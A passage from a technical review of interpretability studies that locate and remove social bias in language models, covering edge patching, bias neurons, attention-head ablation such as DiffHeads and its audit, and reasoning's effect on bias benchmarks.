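Their focus on the first few layers is also a problem, because a high NIE in early feed-forward layers could mean that the model needs these layers to read any word, not that they store stereotypes in particular. Zhang and Nanda note that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task, and Chang and Bergen found that bigram predictions in Pythia depend heavily on the first feed-forward layer. A control with neutral facts about the same subjects would help to distinguish these explanations.

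### Connections behind "us versus them"

Researchers have also looked for bias in the connections between parts of the model smaller than layers. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) did this for gender and nationality bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to "us versus them" bias, a tendency to continue text about "us" more positively than text about "them".

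The prompts put 165 identities into four sentence structures, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The score uses a list of words rated for happiness from 1 to 9. It adds the probabilities of likely next words rated above 6 and subtracts those of likely next words rated below 4. The corrupted input either replaces the identity with "abc" or swaps "we" and "they".

An edge is a connection from one component, such as a feed-forward layer, to a later one, such as an attention head. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, and Llama-3 8B has 542,257. Patching each one separately would take far too long, so Prama and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients:

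$$\text{score}(a \rightarrow b) = \left|\nabla_b L \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\right|$$

The first factor is the sensitivity of the bias score L to small changes at component b. The second is the change in component a's output between the two inputs. An edge scores highly if a's output changes a lot in a direction to which L is sensitive at b. The estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, so it can miss interactions between components.

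The 300 highest-scoring edges were mostly in the middle and late layers. They peaked around layers 8 and 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, layer 25 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2 7B. In Llama-3 8B, they were spread over layers 14 to 23 and 28 to 31.

Prama and colleagues also list the top three edges for each model and condition, 36 in all. All of them start at a feed-forward layer, and 24 lead to an attention head. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers supply associations and attention moves them. But the formula treats an attention head's value vector as its input, so it does not count changes in where the head attends, and an edge that altered only the attention weights would score zero.

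#### How few edges are enough?

Prama and colleagues conclude that a small set of edges accounts for most of the bias, but their results are mixed. When they removed the top 5% of edges, the total attribution score fell by 90% or more in most cases. They had used the same score to rank the edges, so the fall mainly shows that a few edges have most of the estimated importance.

The effect on the bias itself was much smaller. Patching the top 5% of edges with corrupted activations lowered the bias score by 5.7% in GPT-2 Small and 35.5% in Llama-3. When only the top 30 edges were kept, the score for prompts about "us" differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%, so these edges alone did not reproduce most of the behaviour.

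In the baseline scores, prompts about "them" had slightly more positive next words than prompts about "us" in all four models, the opposite of the expected bias. The expected bias appeared only in 30-token continuations, where text about "us" scored higher by 0.057 to 0.108. The edges come from the next-word score, so they may not be the ones that produce the bias in longer text.

#### Damage to general ability

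Prama and colleagues compared the top edges with an equal number of randomly chosen edges. These are the reductions after patching 1% of edges, including the effect on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions:

| Model | Bias score, top edges | Bias score, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
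| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

Patching the top-ranked edges affected the bias score two to four times as much as patching random ones, which is good evidence that the ranking found something relevant. Patching random edges damaged the model about as much as patching the top ones, and it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text more in all four models. Prama and colleagues conclude from the damage that bias is entangled with general language processing, but the damage seems to come from patching so many edges at once, whether or not they have anything to do with bias.

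The lower bias scores are also hard to interpret. In Llama-3, patching the top 1% of edges raised perplexity by more than 100,000, so the model could hardly predict ordinary text. A model this damaged may produce fewer positive and negative words simply because its output no longer makes sense.

#### Changes after fine-tuning

Prama and colleagues tested whether the edges were stable by fine-tuning the models on either Shakespeare's works, which are unrelated to the prompts, or data meant to reduce the bias. In GPT-2 Small, at least 88% of the top 300 edges stayed the same in every comparison. In Llama-2, only 2% of the edges for "us" remained after the Shakespeare training. In Llama-3, none of the edges for "us" remained after the training to reduce bias, although 84% of the edges for both kinds of prompt combined remained.

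This seems to contradict Yahia and colleagues, who found the same locations before and after post-training, but the two studies work at different scales. The top 300 edges are less than 0.1% of those in Llama-3, and many could be replaced by edges with similar scores while the same layers remained important. The contrast between 0% and 84% in one model also suggests that the ranking may be unstable. Repeating the analysis on an unchanged model with different prompts would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning.

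### Single neurons

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron, a still smaller unit, as one entry in the expanded vector inside a feed-forward layer. One set of weights determines which patterns activate it, and another determines what it adds to the running vector. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Switching off a neuron can therefore affect more than the intended behaviour.

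In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) searched for bias neurons in three models, using sentences in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. One of the two methods they compared looks for neurons that activate mainly for one kind of biased sentence, such as those about age, and rarely for neutral ones. The neutral sentences came from Wikipedia and the biased ones from versions of CrowS-Pairs, so this method could also pick up neurons that respond to differences in style.

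The second method measures each neuron's influence on the model's answer. The model has to fill the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men" serves as the measure of bias. The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w in m steps and adds up the effects on the gap:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\left[P\left(\text{Women} \,\Big|\, \tfrac{k}{m}w\right) - P\left(\text{Men} \,\Big|\, \tfrac{k}{m}w\right)\right]$$

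Gamboa and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ questions that do not contain enough information for an answer. They also measured accuracy on general knowledge questions in the four languages:

| Model | Bias, intact | Bias, first method | Bias, second method | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
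| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The second method reduced bias by 22% to 85%, compared with 1% to 20% for the first. The neurons were found with one dataset and tested with another, so the effect is not limited to the sentences used in the search.

The largest reduction, in Llama, came with the largest loss of accuracy, about ten percentage points. The BBQ score falls when a model correctly answers "unknown" more often, but it also falls when the model picks between the two people at random. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore come from random answers. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons, like the one Prama and colleagues made for edges, would help settle this.

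Most of the neurons the second method found were in the last layers, especially the last two of Llama's 32. Neurons for disability bias were an exception, with many in the early layers. The general pattern may partly result from how the method measures bias, because neurons in the last layers act almost directly on the scores of output words and so can easily favour "Women" over "Men". The method also doesn't check whether a neuron favours "Women" in every sentence, including harmless ones.

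#### Overlap between languages

Gamboa and colleagues also selected the top 500 neurons for each language separately. The overlap between two languages ranged from 6.6%, for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo, to 30.6%, for English and Chinese in Llama. Even the lowest overlap in Llama is far above chance, although Gamboa and colleagues describe the neurons for different languages as largely distinct. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only about 0.1%.

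They suggest that models encode bias differently in languages that are rare in the training text. If so, frequency would affect where a bias is located as well as how strong it is. However, the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while those in the other languages covered up to seven kinds of bias, and this difference could explain Filipino's low overlap. Comparing all four languages on gender and sexuality alone would remove this problem.

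Neurons for different kinds of bias overlapped more, by 11.4% to 80.8%. A search for neurons involved in gender bias is therefore likely to find some that also affect bias about nationality or class.

#### Neurons that detect stereotypes without causing them

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) found that activations can be closely related to stereotypes yet have little effect on the output. In one experiment, D'Souza compared GPT-2 Small's activations for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless words in StereoSet sentences. Some activations were more than 700,000 times as high for the stereotyped word as for the alternatives. Such ratios probably result from dividing by values close to zero, since the median ratio was between about 1 and 3.

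When D'Souza switched off the 100 highest-ranked activations of each type, one at a time, the likelihood of the stereotyped words changed by an average of 0.01% to 0.03%. In 41% to 51% of cases, those words became more likely.

In another experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier to tell stereotyped sentences from their counterparts using the outputs of attention heads. Its accuracy was 73% for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the 5% of values that mattered most to the classifier lowered its accuracy to chance. But switching off the most important values inside the models lowered the average StereoSet score only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

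D'Souza attributes the contrast to redundancy. A stereotype could be a direction in the running vector that many components contribute to, so removing a few hundred contributions would leave most of it in place. The competence direction that Fuentes and Mueller found was also in the running vector.

A simpler explanation is that the classifier detected the different words in the two versions of a sentence, such as "dirty" and "clean", rather than what the model associates with any group. D'Souza's own control supports this, because a classifier that used only GPT-2's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, also reached 73%.

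*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that bias is concentrated in small groups of neurons. Suppressing these neurons reduced stereotyped behaviour and had little effect on performance in software engineering tasks. The conclusions may differ because this study looked for neurons that encode stereotyped associations rather than neurons that help a separate classifier. Similarly, Gamboa and colleagues' second method worked better than their first because it was based on how neurons affect the model's own answers.

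### Why the reported locations differ

*It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 1,034 pairs of prompts to study gender-associated language in a 28-layer model. It found the largest effects in layers 0 to 7, but the differences between layers were modest. The divergence between the two sets of output probabilities was 6.4 to 6.6 for those layers and 5.4 for layer 22. This measure counts every change in the output, whether or not it involves bias.

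| Source | Change or contrast | What the score measures | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | "Nurse" replaced with "man" | "He" relative to "she" | A few neurons and attention heads |
| Yahia and colleagues | Noise on the subject | Stereotyped sentence relative to its counterpart | Early layers at the subject; type of layer varies |
| *It's How You Ask* | Paired prompts | Any change in the output | Layers 0 to 7 of 28 |
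| Prama and colleagues | Identity replaced with "abc" | Positive minus negative next words | Middle and late layers |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Neuron raised from zero | One group word relative to another | Last layers |
| D'Souza | Stereotyped and other words | Ratio of activations | Attention in layer 0, feed-forward in layer 4 of 12 |

Some of these results are compatible, since they could describe parts of the same process. To affect the choice of "lazy", an association has to start at "Italy", reach a later token and change the scores of output words. Yahia and colleagues patched the subject, where early layers matter most. Gamboa and colleagues measured the effect on a single answer word, which favours late layers.

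Results also differ between models when the method is the same. Yahia and colleagues used the same sentences, measure and type of noise for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and early attention recovered 0.01 of the preference in one model and 0.78 in the other. The depth of the effect seems to vary less. In three of the four models that Prama and colleagues studied, the effect peaked roughly two thirds to four fifths of the way through the network.

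The choice of method affects where bias is found at least as much as the choice of model. Gamboa and colleagues applied two methods to the same Llama model, and the neurons each method selected had very different effects. The best evidence on the type of corruption comes from Zhang and Nanda, who found large differences when testing facts and names. Prama and colleagues found only small differences between two corruptions in how well 30 edges reproduced the bias score, but both corruptions replaced words. None of the six studies in the table compares noise with replacement on stereotypes.

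Where a study finds bias also depends on which components it examines. Gamboa and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons, as did *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which located demographic bias in models with fewer than four billion parameters. Such studies can find bias in feed-forward layers but cannot show that attention contributes less. D'Souza's classifier had the opposite limitation because it used only the outputs of attention heads.

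These experiments also don't test whether the components that help to produce a stereotype respond more strongly to common associations than to rare ones. Yahia and colleagues have much of the data needed for such a test, with co-occurrence counts from the training text and patching results on StereoSet sentences for both OLMo 2 and Pythia. If attention favours frequent associations, restoring its outputs at later tokens should recover more of the preference in pairs with a strong association in the text.

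Intervening in a layer that is sensitive to patching does not always reduce bias. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this for gender bias in models that process both images and text. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity to patching and the reduction in bias from intervening there was 0.33, so sensitivity accounted for about 11% of the variation in bias reduction. Intervening in the layer with the second-largest patching effect left the bias almost unchanged.

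## Does switching off attention heads remove social bias?

Patching can show which activations a stereotype depends on. Some researchers go further and argue that a few attention heads produce much of a model's social bias, and that developers can reduce the bias by switching those heads off. If they are right, attention helps produce the bias as well as carrying an association from "Italy" to the place where the model chooses between "lazy" and "diligent".

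To switch off, or ablate, a head, a researcher multiplies its output by a mask. The attention layer then adds

$$a = \sum_{h} m_h\,W_h\,z_h$$

to the residual stream. Here z is the weighted sum of values from head h, W is the matrix that turns it into a contribution to the running vector, and m is the mask. A head with a mask of 1 works normally, and one with a mask of 0 contributes nothing. Ablation removes the whole contribution, so it cannot separate how much attention the head gives to "Italy" from what it does with the information it finds there.

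Llama-2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Researchers therefore give each head a bias score and switch off the heads with the highest scores. This method works only if the score measures bias.

### A bias score for each head

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, developed an early form of the method, which a workshop published in 2025. They measure bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the word-embedding test of Caliskan and colleagues to the vectors a transformer computes for words in context. Let X be a set of words stereotyped as female, such as "emotional", and Y a set stereotyped as male. Then

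$$\text{SEAT} = \frac{\left|\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y)\right|}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \text{ and } Y} \qquad\qquad b_h = \frac{\partial\,\text{SEAT}}{\partial m_h}$$

where s(w) is how much closer the word w is to female words such as "she" than to male words such as "he". The bias score b is the slope of SEAT as the mask of head h changes, measured while the head is fully on. A score of 0.02 means that lowering the mask from 1 to 0.9 would reduce SEAT by about 0.002. Extending the slope to zero predicts a total reduction of 0.02, but later layers depend on the head's output, so the real effect of removing it can be quite different.

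BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 each have 144 heads. Most heads had scores close to zero, while a few, spread over all layers, had much higher scores. Some had negative scores, so the measured bias should rise without them. GPT-2 had more strongly negative heads than BERT and a lower SEAT score (0.351 compared with 1.35).

Yang and colleagues then checked the scores in a way that does not use SEAT. They took sentences from a Reddit forum that pair a gender word with a stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and swapped the gender word. In one BERT head with a positive score, the attention from "emotional" to "women" was 0.0167 after rescaling, and it fell to 0.0073 when "men" took its place. The next table gives the t-statistics for this difference over 500 sentences. Values above about 1.65 are significant at the 5% level in their one-sided test:

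| Model and type of bias | Heads with positive scores | Heads with negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 3.18 | −1.48 |
| GPT-2, gender | 2.90 | 0.21 |
| BERT, race | 2.32 | −0.11 |

This check is directly relevant to the claim about attention because it compares attention weights, not just outputs. The heads with positive scores give more weight to the stereotyped group, but the average difference is small, at 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations (each t-statistic divided by the square root of 500). Yang and colleagues did not count how often the words occur together in the training text, so the result does not show that these heads favour frequent pairs.

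Yang and colleagues report that masking a small set of high-scoring heads reduced measured bias and hardly affected language modelling. A fall in SEAT scores would be weak evidence by itself, because they also used SEAT to choose which heads to mask. Alam (2026) notes in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* that Yang and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the evaluation with a different measure of bias. They also masked the heads with the most negative scores for comparison.

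D'Souza cites their result as a reason to look for stereotypes in attention heads, but D'Souza's own ablations of values inside the heads hardly changed the StereoSet score.

### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

SEAT uses lists of words, but people mostly use chatbots to get answers. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore score heads on the answers a model writes, using a method they call DiffHeads.

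The experiment began with 2,516 questions that offer a choice between two groups, such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women". One version of the prompt told the model to answer directly without reasoning, and the other told it to think step by step. Another language model judged an answer fair if the first model declined to choose, and unfair if it picked a group or wrote something discriminatory.

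Across eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, an average of 51.80% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.42% of step-by-step answers. Han and colleagues propose that direct prompts activate certain biased heads that stay mostly inactive when the model reasons.

To find these heads, they measure how closely each head's output points in the direction of the answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[\max\big(0,\;(W_h z_{r,h})\cdot \bar{v}\big)\Big]^2$$

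R is the set of token positions in the answer, and v̄ is an average vector computed from answer tokens. If the dot products at three positions are 3, −2 and 1, the formula replaces the negative one with zero, squares all three values and averages the squares, giving (9 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 3.3. Han and colleagues calculate the scores separately for fair and unfair answers and standardise them within each layer. They then ablate the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

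The method needs access to internal activations, so the tests used two open models. These are the percentages of direct answers that the judge rated unfair. In the two-turn version, the user asks the question first and names the two groups in a second message.

| Model and dialogue | Unchanged | Random heads off | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.93 | 68.07 | 28.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.73 | 27.67 | 10.80 |
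| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.53 | 65.87 | 18.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.07 | 85.27 | 53.60 |

For direct answers, the average of the four percentages fell from 55.1 to 27.9, the 49.4% reduction that Han and colleagues claim. They claim a 40.3% reduction for step-by-step answers.

The paper's own results show that the method harms the models' usefulness somewhat, although the paper claims it does not. Llama's accuracy fell from 58.75% to 52.10% on a test of general knowledge and from 86.28% to 82.11% on school mathematics. Qwen lost about two points on each test.

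An earlier experiment in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. Han and colleagues masked heads in Qwen's last layer that they had tagged as unfair, and the unfairness of direct answers changed by up to 18 points. Masking heads tagged as fair changed it by at most 2 points. Their plot shows only the size of the change, but they describe it in the text as an increase in unfairness. If masking the supposedly biased heads did make answers less fair, that would count against the explanation.

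### What does the score follow?

Alam audited DiffHeads on the same two models, using 60 questions to find the heads and 80 others to test them. The prompts told the model to play a role and choose between two groups. A program labelled each answer unfair if the model committed to one group, fair if the model declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise.

Direct prompts still produced a larger share of unfair answers than step-by-step prompts in both models. In Qwen, the shares were 0.800 for direct prompts and 0.225 for step-by-step ones, a gap of 0.575. In Llama, the gap was 0.611. The program could not classify a third or more of the step-by-step answers, so those shares are less certain, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much.

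Alam then tested whether the head scores might reflect answer length rather than bias, since answers that name a group tend to be shorter than answers that decline to choose. Alam scored the heads a second time, ignoring fairness and comparing answers above and below the median length. In Qwen, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950, and nine of the ten heads with the highest unfairness scores were among the ten with the lowest scores for long answers. In Llama, the correlation was −0.768.

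This looks like strong evidence that DiffHeads finds heads that are active in short answers. To test it, Alam wrote two more prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation and one for a single short sentence. These produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been missing from the original data. Alam kept the same ten heads and correlated their score with length and with the unfair label, separately for each prompt:

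| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step by step | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

Alam had predicted that the heads would follow length, but rejected that explanation after this experiment. If the score depended on length, the correlation between them should have been clearly negative for every prompt, but it was slightly positive for one and almost zero for another. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score.

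Which of the four prompts produced an answer explained 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 43% for length alone and 27% for the unfair label alone. These shares overlap because the prompts also affect length and fairness. After adjusting for the other factors, scores were high for both the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but low for the detailed explanations (about 165), so length alone does not explain the differences between prompts.

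This is a serious problem for DiffHeads because most of its unfair answers come from direct prompts, while many of the fair ones come from step-by-step prompts. Comparing the fair and unfair answers therefore picks up anything that differs between the prompts, including their wording and the answer format.

The score correlated with the unfair label within every prompt. But in the one-sentence answers, "unfair" and "contains the name of a group" agreed in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the program labels an answer unfair only if it names a group. The data therefore can't show whether a head with a high score contributes to a prejudiced choice or just helps the model write the word "men".

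### What happens when the heads are off?

A flawed score could still pick out useful heads by luck, so Alam also ablated them. Han and colleagues do not say clearly which layer the reference direction v̄ comes from, and Alam tried two readings, the final layer and the layer of the head itself. Each reading gave a set of ten heads per model. The unfair share leaves out unclassifiable answers:

| Model | Layer for the reference direction | Unfair, heads on | Unfair, heads off | Unclassifiable, heads off (of 80) |
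|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen | Same as the head | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama | Same as the head | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama | Final | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

In the first three rows, unfairness stayed about the same or rose. The only statistically significant change in those rows was in Qwen's second set, where eight answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way.

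The last row shows a reduction of 0.127, but 31% of the answers were unclassifiable, and Alam attributes the improvement to broken text. The share of 0.582 represents 32 unfair answers out of 55 classifiable ones. Counting the other 25 as "not unfair" would have lowered the share to 32 out of 80, or 0.40, and made the ablation look even better. An automatic check for repeated and garbled words flagged only one of the 80 answers, so the text may have been broken in some other way. However, Alam notes that the check misses minor corruption, and this ablation disturbed the model's next-token probabilities more than any other.

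Another set of 100 questions gives a clearer example. Qwen originally gave 98 unfair answers. With one random set of heads off, it gave 80, but Alam's program could not classify 18 of the new answers. Of the 82 it could classify, 80 were unfair, or 97.6%, which is almost the same share as before.

The effects of random sets of heads also varied widely. Alam drew ten sets for each model, matched to the layers of the selected heads, and excluded those that broke too many answers. The unfair share ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. One random set therefore reduced Qwen's unfairness by 12 points. Han and colleagues report only one random baseline, which is a weak basis for comparison when the range is this wide.

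Ablating a different, control set of heads did change both models' behaviour, so the test could detect effects.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than switching off attention heads. On 61 of the questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 96.7% of the time when the prompt included the role and 18.0% of the time when it didn't. Switching off the selected heads made no difference on the same measure, with a margin of error of about six points.

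The audit used 60 questions to find heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study by Han and colleagues. It covers two models, both compressed to four bits per weight, and Alam did not test whether the compression affected the scores. Alam alone checked the program's labels by hand, and agreed with 87% of them. The original description of the method leaves out details such as the number of heads to select, so Alam may not have reproduced it exactly.

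The audit's eighty questions are too few to rule out a small benefit. But Han and colleagues report that unfairness in single-turn direct answers fell by half in Llama and by two thirds in Qwen, and effects that large would probably have shown up in the audit. The audit is therefore good evidence that the result does not carry over easily to another set of questions, though attention heads may still play a part in social bias.

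### What an ablation says about a head's role

A successful ablation would still leave open what the head does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four findings that researchers often treat as one:

- Removing the head harms a particular behaviour.
- A classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the harm.
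- Moving the output into a different prompt brings the behaviour with it.

Quirke tested attention heads in three models with seven or eight billion parameters each, on simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding times. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Many heads passed the first three checks, but none clearly passed the fourth.

Quirke looked for heads in Qwen that determine whether the model adds or subtracts times. Ablating five heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the original output of the most important head at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. So far, this head appears to be for time arithmetic.

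Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But a control that copied the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

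A similar test for stereotypes could copy a head's output from a sentence about Italy into one about Norway. If the head carries the link between Italy and "lazy", the copy should make "lazy" more likely, and should do so more than a copy from a sentence about a third country without that stereotype. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues ran such a test.

Quirke's results also have limits. The method detected a movable instruction in some cases. In one, inserting a known task direction into an incomplete prompt raised Qwen's success from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the same direction failed when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, so Quirke does not treat the failures as proof that heads never carry such instructions. None of the tasks involved social groups.

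### Does reasoning step by step make attention fairer?

DiffHeads assumes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model fairer by leaving biased heads inactive. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested both parts of this idea for gender bias, with five open models and four benchmarks. Each question offers a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and an option such as "cannot be determined", which is always correct. These are the percentages of correct answers on three of the benchmarks, without and with step-by-step reasoning:

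| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 43.2 → 76.1 | 22.1 → 31.3 | 32.2 → 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 → 94.8 | 64.7 → 79.5 | 59.6 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 95.3 → 92.6 | 81.6 → 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.1 → 92.6 | 78.4 → 69.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 97.2 → 98.8 | 85.1 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 63.9 |

Reasoning helped Llama and Mistral but often made the Qwen models and QwQ worse, even though QwQ's developers had trained it specifically to reason. On StereoSet, QwQ declined to choose as often with reasoning as without it. When it did choose, reasoning increased its lean towards the stereotype from 0.35 to 0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1.

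Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning reduced unfairness in all eight of their models, including Qwen2.5 7B. The format of the questions may explain part of the difference. Pearman and colleagues give the model an option to decline, which it can choose with a single token. Without that option, a model has to write its own refusal, which an instruction to answer directly discourages.

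Pearman and colleagues also compared how much attention each head in the Qwen models and QwQ gave to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers on StereoSet. Some clusters of heads, such as those around layers 14 to 17 in the smaller Qwen model, gave more attention to whichever answer the model then chose. When the model chose "cannot be determined", their attention was balanced between the two. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall but did not consistently make these heads less active.

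This pattern doesn't show that the heads cause the bias. A model may need to attend to an answer to select it, so the same heads might favour the chosen answer in a geography quiz. Pearman and colleagues did not ablate the heads, and they acknowledge that the causal link between attention and biased output is disputed.

They also trained small classifiers to predict the model's answer from its running vector. Most were accurate, and they worked about as well in layers where attention strongly favoured one answer as in layers where it did not. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias is present throughout the running vector and that reasoning changes little inside the model. However, the classifiers show that the model's answer can be predicted from the vector, which is a slightly different claim.

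Pearman and colleagues used classifiers to label 27,308 written chains of reasoning. Logical reasoning appeared about equally often before biased and correct answers. Explicit statements of bias appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, which they describe as the only benchmark released after the models' training data cutoff. They suspect that the models had learned to recognise the older tests. SocioEconomicQA's subject could also partly explain the difference, since it combines gender with wealth and poverty.

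### Attention weights that help a model to decline

Some parts of attention might also help to prevent biased answers. Yang and colleagues had already found heads whose removal should increase bias. In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such parts at a finer scale, among single columns of the query, key and value matrices.

For each social category, they took ten BBQ questions that a model had answered with a stereotype and ten that it had correctly answered with "can't answer". They then measured how much each column affected the model's internal state on every question. They selected columns whose effects were similar within each group of questions but differed between the two groups. These columns made up less than 2% of the model's parameters.

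Switching them off had a dramatic effect on questions that lack the information for an answer. The next table gives the percentage answered correctly:

| Model | Intact | Matched random columns off | Selected columns off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.9 | 63.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.6 | 59.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 76.4 | 68.5 | 2.7 |

Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so a score below 5% means the models almost never chose "can't answer". Switching off the random columns, which came from the same layers and matrices, reduced accuracy by only about 10.5% on average, in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues tried 75 settings of their method and kept the ones with the largest drop, which favours a large effect. But they chose the settings using separate questions from those in the table, so the search alone does not explain the effect.

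This is much stronger evidence than DiffHeads provides that attention affects performance on a bias test. But the score counts only "can't answer" as correct, so it measures whether the model declines to answer. A model that named the stereotyped person and the other person equally often would also score zero. The selected columns may therefore help the model recognise that a question has no answer, whether or not it involves a stereotype. Testing them on neutral questions with missing information would help settle this.

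Switching off the columns also lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 32.7%, so they do not serve only to prevent bias.

Query matrices contained 46% to 50% of the selected columns, value matrices 29% to 32% and key matrices 22% to 23%. But in these models the query matrices have four times as many columns as either of the others, so an even spread would put 67% of the selected columns in the query matrices and 17% in each of the other two. Relative to their size, the value matrices were the most over-represented. Because value matrices do not help set the attention weights, much of the effect may not depend on which words the heads attend to.

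Zhang and colleagues also trained only the selected columns on BBQ questions. Accuracy on questions that didn't give enough information to answer rose to between 97.2% and 98.2%, and general ability stayed about the same. On prompts designed to make the model answer unfairly, Mistral's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 93.8%. Scores for open-ended answers hardly changed.

Training the columns with the largest weights also raised accuracy on BBQ, to between 97.1% and 97.9%, so choosing the right columns was not essential for the gain. The selected columns had a clearer advantage on the adversarial prompts, where they outperformed every other choice of columns in all three models.

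### What a convincing test would need

A researcher who ablates selected heads should compare them with many random sets of the same size from the same layers. Even if the selected heads are no better than random ones, they have a 1 in n + 1 chance of reducing bias more than all n random sets. That chance is 50% with one random set, about 9% with ten, and 5% with 19.

Researchers also have to rule out other explanations by experiment, as Alam's extra prompts did for length. They can prevent length and refusals from affecting the result by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing the probabilities of set answers, such as "lazy" and "diligent" after the same unfinished sentence about Italy. They would still need the same controls as for patching, with Norway in place of Italy and neutral facts about both.

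Ablation, like patching, could be combined with co-occurrence counts. If the heads give frequent associations extra weight, ablating those heads should weaken common stereotypes more than rare ones that the model preferred equally strongly before ablation. None of these studies made that comparison.

Finally, the researcher should check the quality of the same answers used to calculate the bias score, and report unclassifiable ones separately. An ablation can garble answers about people without lowering the model's score on a mathematics test. Alam warns that a developer who looks only at the fairness score could release a damaged model, believing it is fairer.

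## Which design choices cause bias that nobody intended?

Switching off attention heads is an attempt to repair a finished model. Developers could also change the design choices that made the model biased, if they knew which ones did. Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted the possible causes in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they distinguish three kinds of bias:

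- Pre-existing bias comes from society. A corpus in which "lazy" often appears near "Italy" carries it into a model.
- Technical bias comes from the system's design. The mask that stops a language model from reading ahead, for example, also gives the start of a text extra influence.
- Emergent bias arises when people use the system. The recommender that grows more concentrated as its developer retrains it on users' choices is an example.

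Under this definition, a model that predicts rare words badly is biased only if it systematically treats some people unfairly as a result.

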